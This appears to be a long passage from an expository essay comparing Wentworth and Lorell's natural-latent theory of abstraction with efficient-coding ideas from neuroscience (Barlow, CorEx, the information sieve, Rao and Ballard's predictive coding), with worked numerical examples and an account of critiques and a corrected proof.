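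In the paper's version, Alice and Bob assign the same probabilities to two observables, X₁ and X₂. Each explains the dependence between X₁ and X₂ with a latent variable, Λ_A for Alice and Λ_B for Bob, and both variables satisfy the mediation condition. Alice wants a guarantee that Λ_A is a function of Λ_B, whatever Λ_B turns out to be. By the theorem, she has this guarantee if and only if Λ_A is a natural latent.

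One direction is just the result about the smallest mediator. Bob's variable mediates, so it determines Alice's.

The converse shows why the redundancy condition is necessary. Bob could use X₁ itself as his latent variable. This mediates between X₁ and X₂, because once X₁ is fixed it can't vary with X₂. If Alice's guarantee covers this case, her variable must be a function of X₁. Bob could also use X₂, so her variable must be a function of X₂ too. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

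Bob's variable doesn't have to be natural. Even if he tracked every atom in the building, Alice's concept of the boiler setting would still be a function of what he tracks. The guarantee holds in only one direction, because Alice can't recover Bob's atoms from the setting. Wentworth and Lorell propose that speakers can look for parts of the world that have natural latents and attach words to those. They also see a use in science. If an old theory correctly predicted two sets of observations, and its concept is a natural latent over them, then any later theory that fully explains the dependence between them must determine the old concept. Their example is that general relativity has to reduce to Newtonian gravity in the appropriate limit.

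### When natural latents exist

Not every system has a natural latent, and exact ones are rare. For a system with two parts, the redundancy condition requires that f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) with probability one, so the same quantity can be computed from either part alone. The mediation condition requires that the parts be independent given that quantity. An exact natural latent exists if and only if some quantity satisfies both conditions.

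A little noise is enough to rule out an exact natural latent. If every combination of X₁ and X₂ has some chance of occurring, the only functions that always agree are constants. The forty thermometers have no exact natural latent if each independently misreads one morning in a thousand. The boiler is still a very good approximate one, since it mediates perfectly and a single reading leaves only 0.011 bits of uncertainty about it. The result of Wentworth's coin toss is a much poorer candidate, because its record is wrong one time in ten and leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty out of one. The three coins placed to show an even number of heads have no natural latent, even though their total correlation is one bit and there is no noise. No coin carries information about either of the others by itself, so the coins have no repeated information to satisfy the redundancy condition.

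Approximate natural latents tend to occur where many small parts together give a reliable estimate. A single atom reveals little about a gas's temperature, but a chunk much larger than an atom gives a very precise estimate. Similarly, one roll of a die reveals almost nothing about its bias, but any 999 rolls out of 1,000 give about the same estimate, and the approximation is better still when the rolls are treated as two groups of 500. If one component of a system's state stays fixed for a long time while the rest quickly loses all trace of where it started, the fixed component is also an approximate natural latent between the system's current state and its state much later.

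Many everyday concepts are harder to define this way. A single atom in a dog is no evidence that it belongs to a dog rather than a cat. In discussion with readers, Wentworth has accepted that requiring every part to reveal the latent variable is too strict for most such concepts. Requiring only that all the parts but one together reveal it is too lax, because you could lose far more than one atom and still recognise the dog. The right condition presumably lies in between, but he had not found a version that worked.

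### The 2023 critique

Chan, Lang and Jenner wrote *Natural Abstractions* two years before the translation theorem appeared. They supported the general direction of the research. Their main criticism was that the theorems supported the theory's claims less than a reader might suppose.

Critics objected, for instance, that the existing results concerned infinite distances, whereas useful concepts are local. A gear's speed matters to somebody standing next to it, but is lost in the noise in another galaxy. Wentworth agreed, and the error bounds in *Natural Latents* largely address this objection. Critics also objected that what counts as redundant depends on how one divides the world into parts. Wentworth replied that physical locality strongly favours one way of dividing it.

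Another gap is that information theory measures how much one variable determines about another but ignores how hard the calculation is. Cryptographers use functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. If no two inputs to such a function give the same output, the output still determines the input completely. So Alice's concept could be a function of Bob's even if nobody could ever compute it. Wentworth agreed with this too, and said he was by then working mainly on representation. *Natural Latents* doesn't address this gap.

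The mathematics also doesn't separate one concept from another. People treat a gear's speed and temperature as two things, but the theory combines all the redundant information into a single natural latent. Any reversible scrambling of the two numbers would count as the same latent, so the uniqueness result gives no reason to prefer speed and temperature to some arbitrary mixture of them.

Wentworth had also called it "basically proven" that a summary much smaller than the system can capture what matters far away. His critics pointed out that no theorem covered the size of the summary, and he conceded that he had been overexcited. They also noted that no theorem showed that learning or evolution leads minds to these abstractions. The argument from narrow channels and unreliable inputs doesn't prove this either.

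They disagreed more over method. Chan, Lang and Jenner wanted precise statements, full proofs and experiments, and they worried that nobody had run a major empirical test nearly two years after Wentworth announced the project with that aim. Wentworth answered that he had run some simple checks on networks that read handwritten digits. He said he was trying to get to the right answers quickly, and that adding formal detail before finding the right definitions is wasted effort. One of the three critics wrote in a later review that he stood by the criticisms, and that Wentworth's writing had been "wildly more optimistic" than his own view.

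### An error and its repair

*Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* uses an older definition of natural latents, which has a weaker redundancy condition. Any one part must give about as much information about the latent variable as all the parts together, but even all the parts may leave the variable uncertain. Latent variables of this kind are called stochastic, and those that meet the stricter condition are called deterministic.

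A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025; ∃ means "there exists") gave the example of a bathroom whose temperature affects whether the mirror is foggy and whether you have goose pimples. If you know the temperature, learning about one doesn't help you predict the other. And once you have looked at the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature by checking your skin. But you still don't know the exact temperature, so the temperature is only a stochastic natural latent. The deterministic natural latent would be coarser, roughly whether the room is on the foggy side of the threshold.

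The stricter, deterministic definition gives much cleaner results about translation. The forum version of *Natural Latents* says that an earlier draft used the stochastic definition and needed an "ugly and confusing caveat" throughout. Wentworth and Lorell switched after proving, in August 2025, that wherever a stochastic natural latent exists, a deterministic one exists with errors of comparable size. If that were true, they would lose little by working with the deterministic kind.

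The proof depended on a result that Wentworth and Lorell had published a day earlier, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy (Approximately)*. They claimed that replacing a latent variable with a fresh one, drawn using only one of the two parts, increases the error in redundancy at most ninefold. In October, Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a counterexample in which the error grew more than tenfold. By adjusting its numbers, Wentworth and Lorell could make the error grow without limit, so a larger constant wouldn't have fixed the result. The proof of this result had scaled all the errors down towards zero and then used an approximation that is valid for small differences. But the scaling also shrank the probabilities, so some of the differences did not get smaller relative to them. Wentworth and Lorell had found similar cases in their numerical searches and attributed them to rounding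 error. Wentworth now thought it more than 80 per cent likely that the flaw was fatal to a large part of the theory.

It removed the reason for thinking that the theorems in *Natural Latents* also covered cases like the bathroom, but it didn't affect the theorems themselves, whose proofs don't use the resampling result. Within weeks, Lorell (2025) proved a version of the resampling result that uses a different measure of error, in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the Jensen-Shannon Divergence*. The larger claim stayed open until the following summer.

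Lorell (2026), in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*, reported a proof that he had produced with language models over about a month. Written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, it shows that for any two variables with finitely many values, the smallest total error of a deterministic natural latent is at most 1,771 times the total error of any stochastic one. Someone who had independently formalised the same conjecture confirmed that the proof also establishes their version, which makes it somewhat less likely that Lorell correctly proved the wrong statement. The proof does little to help explain why the result holds, and Lorell says he hasn't gone through its workings at all carefully.

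If a stochastic latent's errors add up to a thousandth of a bit, a C of 1,771 guarantees a deterministic latent with errors of no more than 1.8 bits. That bound is useless for a concept like the state of the boiler, which carries only one bit. Contributors to the discussion have since reported machine-checked proofs that bring C down to 96, which would lower the bound to less than a tenth of a bit. They have also reported a machine-checked proof that C can't be lower than 1.948, and Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that its true value is about 2.

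## Do the two ideas contradict each other in the mathematics?

### Four patches with one bit in common

Efficient coding involves removing redundancy, while natural abstraction involves looking for it, so the two theories seem to conflict. We can work out how far they do with an invented example small enough to calculate by hand.

Suppose a photograph of a wall is divided into four patches. The sun is out in half of all such photographs, and every patch shows whether it is. Each patch may also have a crack, a stain and a nail, each present with probability one half and independent of everything else. A patch therefore holds four fair bits, one shared with the other patches and three private to it.

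The separate entropies add up to 4 × 4 = 16 bits. The joint entropy is 13 bits, since one bit for the sun and twelve for the marks describe the whole photograph. The total correlation is 16 − 13 = 3 bits.

The obvious efficient code has thirteen elements, one for the sun and one for each possible mark. The elements are independent and each is on half the time, so the code has no redundancy, and the whole photograph can be reconstructed from it. The natural latent over the four patches is a single bit, the state of the sun. It can be read from any one patch, and it accounts for all the dependence between the patches.

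The three bits that the code removes are surplus copies of the sun's state, and the natural latent is the information that those copies repeat. The code removes the copies but keeps the natural latent as one of its thirteen elements. The two theories differ only on the twelve private bits, which an efficient code has to store and a natural latent leaves out.

### One factorisation

The agreement about the copies doesn't depend on the example. Let Λ be any variable that someone could calculate from the parts X₁ to Xₙ. Suppose we describe the system in two steps, first giving Λ and then describing each part separately, using Λ but ignoring the other parts. With ideal coding, the average length of this description is

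L = H(Λ) + H(X₁|Λ) + … + H(Xₙ|Λ).

No lossless description can be shorter on average than the joint entropy. Because Λ comes from the parts, the joint entropy equals H(Λ) + H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ). Subtracting it from L gives the number of wasted bits:

L − H(X₁, …, Xₙ) = H(X₁|Λ) + … + H(Xₙ|Λ) − H(X₁, …, Xₙ | Λ) = TC(X|Λ).

The last expression is the total correlation that remains once Λ is known. Wentworth and Lorell use the same quantity to measure the error in the mediation condition, so a variable that mediates to within ε bits gives a description within ε bits of the shortest possible. Finding a variable that explains the dependence between the parts is the same task as making what is left of each part independent of the rest.

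If Λ is the state of the sun, describing the wall takes 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 13 bits, none of them wasted. If Λ is whether the first patch has a crack, the description takes 1 + 3 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 bits. Three of those are wasted, as many as with no summary.

But length alone doesn't identify the sun as the right choice of Λ. The total is also 13 bits if Λ is the entire contents of the first patch (4 + 0 + 3 + 3 + 3) or the whole photograph (13 bits in the first step and none afterwards). Every mediator derived from the photograph gives the same total. The redundancy condition determines what belongs in the summary and what counts as detail. It excludes the crack in the first patch because the other three patches contain no information about it. Efficient-coding theory has no equivalent condition, since the code is equally short wherever the division falls.

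### Explaining correlations

This mathematics is much older than natural abstraction. Satosi Watanabe introduced total correlation in 1960. Barlow recalls that around the time he and Attneave were writing about the senses, Watanabe was arguing that redundancy is important for inductive reasoning. The name "total correlation" is slightly misleading, because the quantity covers every kind of statistical dependence. *Maximally Informative Hierarchical Representations of High-Dimensional Data* (2014) suggests thinking of it as total dependence instead.

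Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2014), in *Discovering Structure in High-Dimensional Data Through Correlation Explanation*, turned it into a learning method, which they call CorEx. In its simplest form, CorEx looks for a variable Y, calculated from the data and limited to k possible values, that maximises

TC(X;Y) = TC(X) − TC(X|Y) = I(X₁;Y) + … + I(Xₙ;Y) − I(X₁, …, Xₙ; Y).

TC(X) depends only on the data, so this is the same as minimising the mediation error. The form on the right sums the information each part gives about Y and subtracts the information they give together, so repetition across parts raises the score. On the wall, the sun scores 4 − 1 = 3, which is the entire total correlation, while a crack in one patch scores 1 − 1 = 0. CorEx therefore favours information that many parts repeat and ignores variables unrelated to the rest.

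The limit k partly substitutes for the redundancy condition. If Y can take only two values, the sun is the best choice. If it can take four, the sun together with a crack also scores 5 − 2 = 3, so the method does not favor leaving the crack out.

Ver Steeg and Galstyan tried CorEx on a personality survey in which about ten thousand people rated fifty statements, such as "I am the life of the party". The survey's designers meant each statement to measure one of five traits. CorEx sorted the statements into exactly those five groups without being given the number of groups, while the standard methods made mistakes even though they were given it. Independent component analysis came closest, but it assumes that the causes are independent, and traits such as extraversion and agreeableness are correlated. This form of CorEx requires the answers to be independent given the traits, but it allows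 the traits to depend on one another, and a second layer of variables can explain that dependence.

The result is impressive, though the designers had deliberately put the five groups there. A test on 18,846 posts to online discussion groups shows more about what repetition picks out. Some of the variables CorEx found matched broad subjects, but others matched individual authors perfectly, because these authors ended their posts with long quotations that the signature filter had missed. The words of a quotation always occur together, so they have a high total correlation whether or not anyone would count the quotation as a concept.

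The method has since had many other uses. For instance, *Functional Connectome of the Human Brain with Total Correlation* (2022) applies it to connections in the brain, because calculating total correlation directly isn't feasible for so many variables.

Ver Steeg (2017), in *Unsupervised Learning via Total Correlation Explanation*, presents CorEx as a way of formalising Barlow's 1961 idea that the brain learns from redundancy in its sensory input. He compares what several methods try to optimise. Independent component analysis minimises TC(Y), the dependence between the elements of the code. Methods that look for common information minimise TC(X|Y), the dependence between the parts of the data that the code leaves unexplained. CorEx with a single layer of variables minimises the sum of the two:

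TC(X|Y) + TC(Y).

For the wall, this sum is zero if Y is just the state of the sun. It is also zero if Y is the thirteen-element code, because those elements are independent of one another and leave nothing unexplained. The two theories' answers therefore score equally well on an objective that combines their aims, and the choice between them depends on how many variables the method may use. If the aim were only to maximise the information Y carries about the photograph, the thirteen-element code would be better, because it carries 13 bits and the state of the sun carries one. Ver Steeg objects to that aim because memorising the data achieves it.

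*Common information*, which Aaron Wyner introduced in 1975, is the information in the most succinct variable that makes the others independent. An exact natural latent is always the most succinct mediator, but a system without a natural latent still has common information. For instance, if the three coins are placed so that the number of heads is even, any variable that makes them independent has to specify which side of each coin is up. Their common information is therefore two bits, which is all the information in the three coins.

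### Keeping or discarding the remainder

Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2015), in *The Information Sieve*, made the factorisation into a step-by-step procedure. The first step finds a variable Y that explains as much of the dependence in the data as possible. The second replaces each part Xᵢ with a remainder that carries no information about Y, but from which, together with Y, one can recover Xᵢ exactly. They prove that the total correlation then splits in two:

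TC(X) = TC(remainder) + TC(X;Y),

where the remainder includes Y itself as one of its variables. On the wall, the first step finds the sun and the second leaves the twelve marks, so the equation reads 3 = 0 + 3. In less tidy data, the remainder still contains some dependence, and the procedure starts again on the remainder. It stops when it can find no more dependence to explain.

The procedure is the same for both ideas until the last decision, which is whether to keep the final remainder. Keeping it along with the explanatory variables gives a lossless code whose elements are independent, or nearly so, as efficient coding recommends. Ver Steeg and Galstyan report that such a code beat standard compression schemes on a benchmark. Throwing the remainder away leaves a lossy summary of what the parts had in common, which is close to what natural abstraction recommends.

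A perfect remainder exists for any data with finitely many values, but in practice the remainder may need so many values that nobody could estimate their probabilities from a limited sample.

### Signal or noise?

The wall was an easy case because no crack could be mistaken for sunshine. Continuous readings mix shared and private variation in the same number. Suppose that four patches give the readings

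Xᵢ = Z + Nᵢ,

where Z is a value that they share, such as the brightness of the light, and Nᵢ is private to each patch. All five quantities are independent and Gaussian with a variance of 1. Each reading then has a variance of 2, and any two readings have a covariance of 1.

The covariance matrix has eigenvalues 5, 1, 1 and 1, which are the variances along four uncorrelated directions. The direction with a variance of 5 is the sum of the readings divided by two. The other three are contrasts between readings, such as (X₁ − X₂)/√2. Z cancels out of every contrast, so they contain only private detail.

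Whitening makes the four variances equal by multiplying the shared direction by 1/√5, or about 0.45, and leaving the contrasts unchanged. The contrasts then account for three quarters of the output variance. One fifth of the variance in the shared direction is also private variation, because the Nᵢ don't entirely cancel when we add the four readings. Z therefore accounts for a fifth of the total variance after whitening, down from half before.

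Natural abstraction does the opposite, keeping an estimate of Z and discarding the contrasts. These readings have no exact natural latent, because any combination of values can occur. Z mediates perfectly between the readings, but given a single reading, Z still has a standard deviation of about 0.7. If each part were a group of 500 patches instead, this standard deviation would fall to about 0.045, and Z, rounded to a sensible precision, would be a reasonable approximation to a natural latent.

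This is a real disagreement, but it depends on what the private variation is. If it is texture that an animal needs to see, discarding it loses information about the scene. If it is random error in the receptors, all the information about the scene is information about Z, and a code that maximises that information also keeps only the average. The average of the four readings is Z plus an error with a variance of 1/4, so it carries

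½ log₂ (1.25 / 0.25) = 1.16 bits

about Z. The four readings together carry exactly the same amount. The contrasts are independent of both Z and the average, so knowing them as well adds nothing.

The reliability of the outputs also matters. Suppose that a code has a total output variance of 4 to spend, and that each output then picks up some independent noise. We can compare a code that whitens the readings with one that spends everything on the average:

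| Code | Noise variance in each output | Information about the four readings | Information about Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitening | 0.01 | 13.3 bits | 1.13 bits |
| Average only | 0.01 | 4.3 bits | 1.15 bits |
| Whitening | 1 | 2.0 bits | 0.37 bits |
| Average only | 1 | 1.2 bits | 0.74 bits |

When the outputs have very little noise, whitening triples the information they carry about the readings and loses almost none about Z, because a reliable output can still carry Z even after its share of the variance has shrunk. When the noise is heavy, whitening halves the information about Z. So the conflict is serious only when the outputs are too noisy to carry everything.

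Ver Steeg, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Sifting Common Information from Many Variables*, applied the sieve to readings of this form, each a shared value plus Gaussian noise. Their version subtracts from each reading whatever Y predicts. In the four-patch case, Y is the average (up to a change of scale), and the remainders are the differences from it. These differences always add up to zero, so they aren't independent, and any two have a correlation of −1/3. Subtracting Z itself would leave the independent Nᵢ, but the code has only an estimate of Z. With a thousand readings, the correlation is only −1/999.

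In one test, they spread a fixed amount of information about a single source over more and more variables, some much noisier than others. Almost any standard method could recover the source when there were few variables, but only the sieve recovered it accurately when there were many. Principal component analysis can go wrong because it looks for the direction of greatest variance, and one very noisy variable may vary more than anything the variables share.

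Another test used ten independent Gaussian sources, each affecting its own set of variables. Independent component analysis can't separate such sources, because every rotation of them is equally independent. The sieve separated them because one of the original sources is enough to explain the dependence within a set of variables, whereas after a rotation it takes a combination of all ten. Making the elements of a code independent is therefore a different requirement from making the parts of the world independent given the code, and in this test only the second identified the causes. The simulated data had exactly the structure that the sieve assumes, so the result doesn't show how well it would work on data with a different structure.

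### A circuit with both halves

A brain with enough neurons can represent both the shared value and the private detail. Barlow argues that in early vision, when neighbouring cells inhibit each other and leave out low spatial frequencies, other nerve fibres in many cases carry those frequencies. The brain then keeps the information, although people often cite this inhibition as an example of rejecting redundancy. Separating slow changes from fine detail makes both easier to detect, because the slow changes no longer interfere with the detail.

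Rajesh Rao and Dana Ballard's 1999 model of the visual cortex has a similar division of labour. It is an example of *predictive coding*, in which a higher level of the brain predicts the activity of a lower level and receives back the errors in its predictions. Each level has some neurons that hold an estimate r of the causes of its input, and others that signal errors. In the linear form of the model, a matrix of connection strengths U converts the causes into a predicted input, Ur. The estimate settles where it minimises

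E = |I − Ur|² / σ² + |r − r_td|² / σ_td² + g(r).

Here I is the input, r_td is the value of r that the level above predicts, and g(r) is a penalty on activity. The variances σ² and σ_td² measure the noise in the two sources of evidence, so the noisier one gets less weight. Over a longer period, the connection strengths also change to reduce E.

For the four patches, a single estimate r is enough to predict every reading, and the penalty is r² because Z has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Suppose the readings are 3, 1, 2 and 2. At first r is 0, so the errors equal the readings and add up to 8. Each step changes r by one tenth of the difference between the summed errors and r. The estimate rises to 0.8, 1.2, 1.4 and 1.5 before settling at 1.6, slightly below the average reading of 2 because of the penalty. The errors are now 1.4, −0.6, 0.4 and 0.4. The circuit holds its estimate of what the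 patches share, r, separately from its estimate of their private detail, the errors, and adding the two restores the original readings.

Rao and Ballard also interpret E as the length of the code for the causes and the errors, so minimising it means searching for a short two-step description like the one above. But the circuit as a whole uses five numbers to represent four readings, so it isn't a compressed code. It saves only on the signals that travel forward, which are small whenever the predictions are good.

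Rao and Ballard trained the model on patches from five photographs of natural scenes. At the lower level, the connection strengths came to resemble edges and bars. The error neurons behaved like certain cells in the visual cortex that respond to a short bar but much less to one that extends beyond their receptive field. In natural scenes, a short edge is usually part of a longer one, so the higher level can predict a long bar well, which leaves little error. With feedback from above, 28 of the 32 error neurons they examined showed this property. When they switched the feedback off, only five did. This supports predictive coding as an explanation of how the real cells behave, though they accept that inhibition within one area of the cortex could also produce some of these effects.

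The neurons that hold the causes are the closest thing in the circuit to a natural latent. They explain the input well enough to leave errors that the model treats as independent noise, which is roughly the mediation condition. But nothing in E corresponds to the redundancy condition. Even an edge that appears in only one patch can be a cause if including it reduces the error by more than it adds to the penalty. The model's higher level had 128 neurons to represent the causes of 96 responses from the level below, enough to copy every response, so only the penalties, not a shortage of neurons, pushed it to summarise.

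## Why did Barlow and others revise the redundancy-reduction hypothesis?

### Redundancy as a source of knowledge

Long before Rao and Ballard published their model in 1999, Barlow was as interested in what an animal can learn from redundancy as in how it might save impulses. In *Unsupervised Learning*, Barlow (1989) asked what use the brain can make of sensory information that arrives without reward or punishment. He answered that the redundancy in this information supplies the knowledge in the brain's "maps" and "working models" of its surroundings. Some of that knowledge comes from simple averages, variances and covariances. An animal with a model of what usually happens can compare each new message with it and notice unexpected events at once.

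Barlow still wanted the elements of the code to be independent, but now because independence helps an animal learn. Suppose element A is active on 20 per cent of occasions and element B on 10 per cent. If they are independent, A should occur without B on 18 per cent. The animal can therefore judge whether food follows "A without B" more often than chance would predict, even though it has no element for that combination. In *The knowledge used in vision and where it comes from* (1997), Barlow argued that some of this knowledge comes from analysing the redundancy in sensory messages, and he objected to the view that knowledge acts on vision only from the top down.

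In his 2001 review, Barlow rejected the phrase "stripping away redundancy to leave the information that is biologically important". The phrase confuses a reversible code with a selective one, and it wrongly implies that redundancy is useless. An animal has to identify redundancy because redundancy is the main source of what it learns from experience about the structure of its environment. Barlow therefore emphasized "knowledge and recognition of the redundancy, not its reduction".

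He also thought that Shannon's model fitted the brain badly. Shannon's sender knows the statistics of the messages in advance and can wait for a whole block of messages before coding them. An animal has to learn the statistics as it goes, and a delay could kill it.

### Two million fibres and a thousand million neurons

Barlow changed his mind about compression partly because of anatomy. A person's two optic nerves contain just over two million fibres, but the primary visual cortex alone has about a billion neurons. If the capacity of the code increases and the information doesn't, redundancy in Shannon's sense must increase. Even the retina may compress less than it seems to. Receptors greatly outnumber optic nerve fibres, but they respond much more slowly, and in moderate or bright light only a small proportion are within their working range.

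At first Barlow hoped that low firing rates would solve the problem, since a neuron that hardly ever fires has little capacity. His 1961 formula shows how low the rates would have to be. Suppose every neuron has 100 moments a second at which it could fire, and optic nerve fibres fire ten times a second. Cortical neurons firing once a second would still have about 86 times the total capacity of the nerves. To match the nerves, each would have to fire about once every two and a half minutes. *Understanding Auditory Spectro-Temporal Receptive Fields and Their Changes with Input Statistics* gives a lower ratio of 100 neurons to one. With that ratio, neurons firing once a second would still have 17 times the capacity. Barlow gave up this solution because recordings from unanaesthetised animals had raised estimates of cortical firing rates, and he found no convincing evidence for a large reserve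 of nearly silent neurons.

Simoncelli (2003), in *Vision and the statistics of the visual environment*, replied that the argument usually rests on the assumption that all neurons have the same coding capacity. Spreading information over more neurons needn't increase redundancy if those neurons use a different kind of code. He mentioned low firing rates, which Barlow had already considered and found insufficient, but also suggested that cortical neurons may encode information over longer periods. The cortex could then hold more information at any moment than the nerves are delivering, because it would also hold some from the recent past. This is possible, but Simoncelli gave no figures to show that it is enough to explain the difference in capacity.

 

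A stronger objection is that Shannon's redundancy includes the capacity that rarely active neurons leave unused. Adding many such neurons increases redundancy but doesn't necessarily increase the dependence between neurons. So the neuron count is evidence that the cortex has spare capacity, but it doesn't show that cortical neurons duplicate one another. Simoncelli suggested a more realistic prediction, that each stage of processing should reduce the dependence between neurons without necessarily removing it. Testing this requires recordings, and in 2003 nobody had compared the retina and the visual cortex in this way.

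### What is left for the cortex to remove

Zhaoping (2014), in *V1 and information coding*, accepts that the retina codes efficiently but doubts that the primary visual cortex (V1) does the same. She argues that most of the redundancy in images is second-order, meaning that it comes from correlations between pairs of points, and that the retina removes much of it. Higher-order redundancy, which involves more than two points at once, is smaller but contains much of the useful information about objects. Since V1 also has far more neurons than it needs to represent the image, she concludes that it must have some other important function.

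The claim about size has some support. In *Local correlations, information redundancy, and the sufficient pixel depth in natural images*, Petrov and Zhaoping (2003) estimated that correlations between two pixels produce a redundancy of 50 per cent, and that correlations among three add only 4 per cent. But the estimate that Graham and Field cite, that the pairwise share is only about 40 per cent, is evidence against the claim. In *Natural Image Coding in V1*, Eichhorn, Sinz and Bethge (2009) object that the low estimates of higher-order redundancy assume that it is negligible beyond three pixels, while later work that included longer distances found substantially more. Total redundancy is "intrinsically hard" to estimate, as *New Estimate for the Redundancy of Natural Images* puts it, so the pairwise and higher-order shares remain uncertain.

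Eichhorn and his colleagues then measured how much redundancy the edge-like filters of independent component analysis remove. They compared these filters with others that remove only pairwise correlations and have no particular orientation. The edge-like filters reduced total correlation by only about 3 per cent more than a random choice of decorrelating filters. The edge-like filters also did worse than principal component analysis at reconstructing images from a limited number of bits. These results support Zhaoping's conclusion about V1 without depending on her estimate of higher-order redundancy. They also weaken the argument for efficient coding based on the resemblance between these filters and simple cells, because optimizing an objective can produce edge-like filters even when they improve it only slightly.

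Zhaoping's point about objects holds for the images, since a whitened photograph still shows the objects' outlines. But it is an objection only to the idea that the cortex discards higher-order structure. A reversible code would keep the information about objects and might make it easier to use.

### Counting events

Barlow next argued that compressed codes are bad for learning. To learn that one event predicts another, an animal has to compare how often they occur together with how often they would coincide by chance, so it has to count them in some way. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow (2001), in *The Limits of Counting Accuracy in Distributed Neural Representations*, worked out how accurately it could count. Counting is easy if each event has its own cell. If a pattern of activity across many cells represents the event, the same cells also respond to other events, which interfere with the count.

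Suppose an animal meets a snake on 1 per cent of occasions and has to estimate that frequency from a cell that responds to snakes but also to other things on another 49 per cent. Over 1,000 occasions the cell will be active about 500 times. If the animal knows the average number of other events, it can subtract 490 and get 10, which is right on average. But the number of other events varies by chance, so the estimate has a standard deviation of about 16. With a cell that responded only to snakes, the standard deviation would be about 3.

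Gardner-Medwin and Barlow measure this loss by statistical efficiency, the smallest possible variance divided by the actual variance. Here it is about 10/250, or 4 per cent, so the animal would need 25 times as much experience for an equally reliable estimate. If the cell responded to other things only as often as to snakes, the efficiency would be about 50 per cent. Combining several cells also helps, provided that they respond to different things besides snakes, but it requires more cells.

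Overlap causes the most trouble in the codes that use the fewest neurons, because each neuron is active about half the time. Such a code needs only log₂ R neurons to distinguish R states, so ten neurons can distinguish 1,024. But Barlow reports that in the simpler of the two models, counting R states reliably takes about R neurons.

The second model, in which connections between the cells also change with experience, does better. At 50 per cent efficiency, it can count between a tenth and a quarter as many events as it has synapses. A thousand cells, all connected to one another, would have about a million synapses, so they could count at least 100,000 events. The requirement of one neuron per state therefore applies only to the simpler model. But counting 100,000 events with a thousand cells still takes far more cells than telling them apart, which could be done with 17.

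The argument doesn't show that every event should have its own cell, because distributed codes can detect and count events that nobody foresaw. Gardner-Medwin and Barlow regard this versatility as a real advantage. The argument also doesn't count against compression in the optic nerve, since Barlow accepts that a redundancy-reducing code is the right one for transmitting information. The nerve could carry a compact code that the cortex then unpacks for learning, and that would help explain why the cortex needs so many more neurons.

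His general point is that the best code depends on what the brain will do with the information. *Bayesian efficient coding* gives a mathematical version of this point. In this version, whitening can be a poor choice even with little noise, if errors matter in a way that Shannon's measure doesn't capture.

### Probabilities for decisions

Barlow wanted accurate counts because an animal needs probabilities to decide what to do. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H about the world after the senses have supplied data D:

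P(H|D) = P(D|H) × P(H) / P(D).

Suppose that a snake is nearby on 1 per cent of occasions. The grass rustles on 90 per cent of the occasions when there is a snake and on 5 per cent of the occasions when there is not. After a rustle, the probability of a snake is 0.009/0.0585, or about 15 per cent. An animal that overestimated the frequency of snakes by one standard deviation would put this probability at 32 per cent if it used the cell that also responds to many other things, and at 19 per cent if it used a cell that responds only to snakes.

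Ignoring dependence between signals can cause worse errors. If the grass always moves when it rustles, an animal that has heard the rustle learns nothing more from seeing the movement. If it treated the movement as a second, independent sign of the same strength, it would put the probability of a snake at 77 per cent. Barlow warned that ignoring such redundancy could lead to "catastrophic errors".

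This argument concerns what a good decision requires and doesn't show that neurons represent probabilities. Barlow suggested that evolution might set some property of a cell to an initial probability, which experience then adjusts, but he admitted that it would be difficult to match the terms of Bayes' rule to measurable quantities in the brain. Bayes' rule also gives no reason to prefer one reversible code to another, since they all contain the same information. A code that makes the probabilities easy to access is better only if the brain would otherwise have trouble accessing them, and the evidence for that comes from the argument about counting.

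### From hidden to manifest redundancy

Barlow replaced the original hypothesis with the idea that coding should turn *hidden redundancy* into *manifest redundancy*. Hidden redundancy lies in the joint probabilities of several elements, while manifest redundancy lies in how often single elements are active.

In the apartment building, each of the forty thermometers reads warm on half of all mornings. Its own record looks like a series of coin tosses, so all 39 bits of redundancy are hidden. Suppose we recode the readings into forty new elements. The first is active when the first thermometer reads warm, and each of the others is active only when its thermometer disagrees with the first. As long as the thermometers agree, those thirty-nine elements stay inactive. The forty elements still carry one bit between them, so Shannon's redundancy is still 39 bits, but it is now easy to see. If one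 of those thirty-nine ever becomes active, a thermometer has gone wrong.

Barlow's 1961 code for two fibres already did something similar when it moved the dependence between the fibres into unequal use of each one. He had presented its economy of impulses as a form of redundancy reduction, and in 2001 he thought it better to regard it as a way of putting redundancy into a standard form. Field (1987) had described the tuning of simple cells in much the same terms, as well suited to converting higher-order redundancy into first-order redundancy. (Field counts correlations between neighbouring pixels as higher-order, whereas Zhaoping calls them second-order.)

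If all the redundancy is manifest, the code is factorial, so the frequencies of single elements determine the probability of any combination. Eichhorn and colleagues therefore treat redundancy reduction as a way of estimating the probabilities of images, which makes sense even when compression is unnecessary. They note that Barlow later preferred the term "redundancy exploitation".

But a code without hidden redundancy isn't always good for counting. Suppose sixteen events are equally common. Giving each event its own cell avoids overlap, but activity in one cell then rules out activity in the others, so the cells have a total correlation of about 1.4 bits. Four neurons, each active half the time, could represent the same events with no dependence. The animal could then multiply the neurons' frequencies instead of counting events, and would correctly get one in sixteen for each event. But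 suppose the world changed so that only two events occurred, equally often, one activating all four neurons and the other none. Each neuron would still be active half the time, so multiplying would still give one in sixteen for each event, when the correct frequency is one in two.

Barlow noted that negative correlations between elements reduce overlap but add to Shannon's redundancy. He wondered whether the brain should aim to reduce overlap rather than Shannon's redundancy, but he didn't settle the question.

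### How close this comes to a theory of concepts

Without the emphasis on compression, Barlow's view is much closer to natural abstraction. In both views, a mind should find the structure behind repeated observations and represent it explicitly. In the recoded thermometer readings, the first element is the state of the boiler, which is also the natural latent.

Barlow also thought the brain should gather scattered evidence into summaries. An animal in a hurry at a fork in the road needs a simple sign of where food or safety lies, not the detailed evidence behind it. A cell that is active at only one moment in a thousand conveys about ten bits when it fires, enough to help considerably in recognising an object or changing a goal. In 1972 he had proposed that a fairly small number of active "cardinal cells" of this kind represent what an animal perceives.

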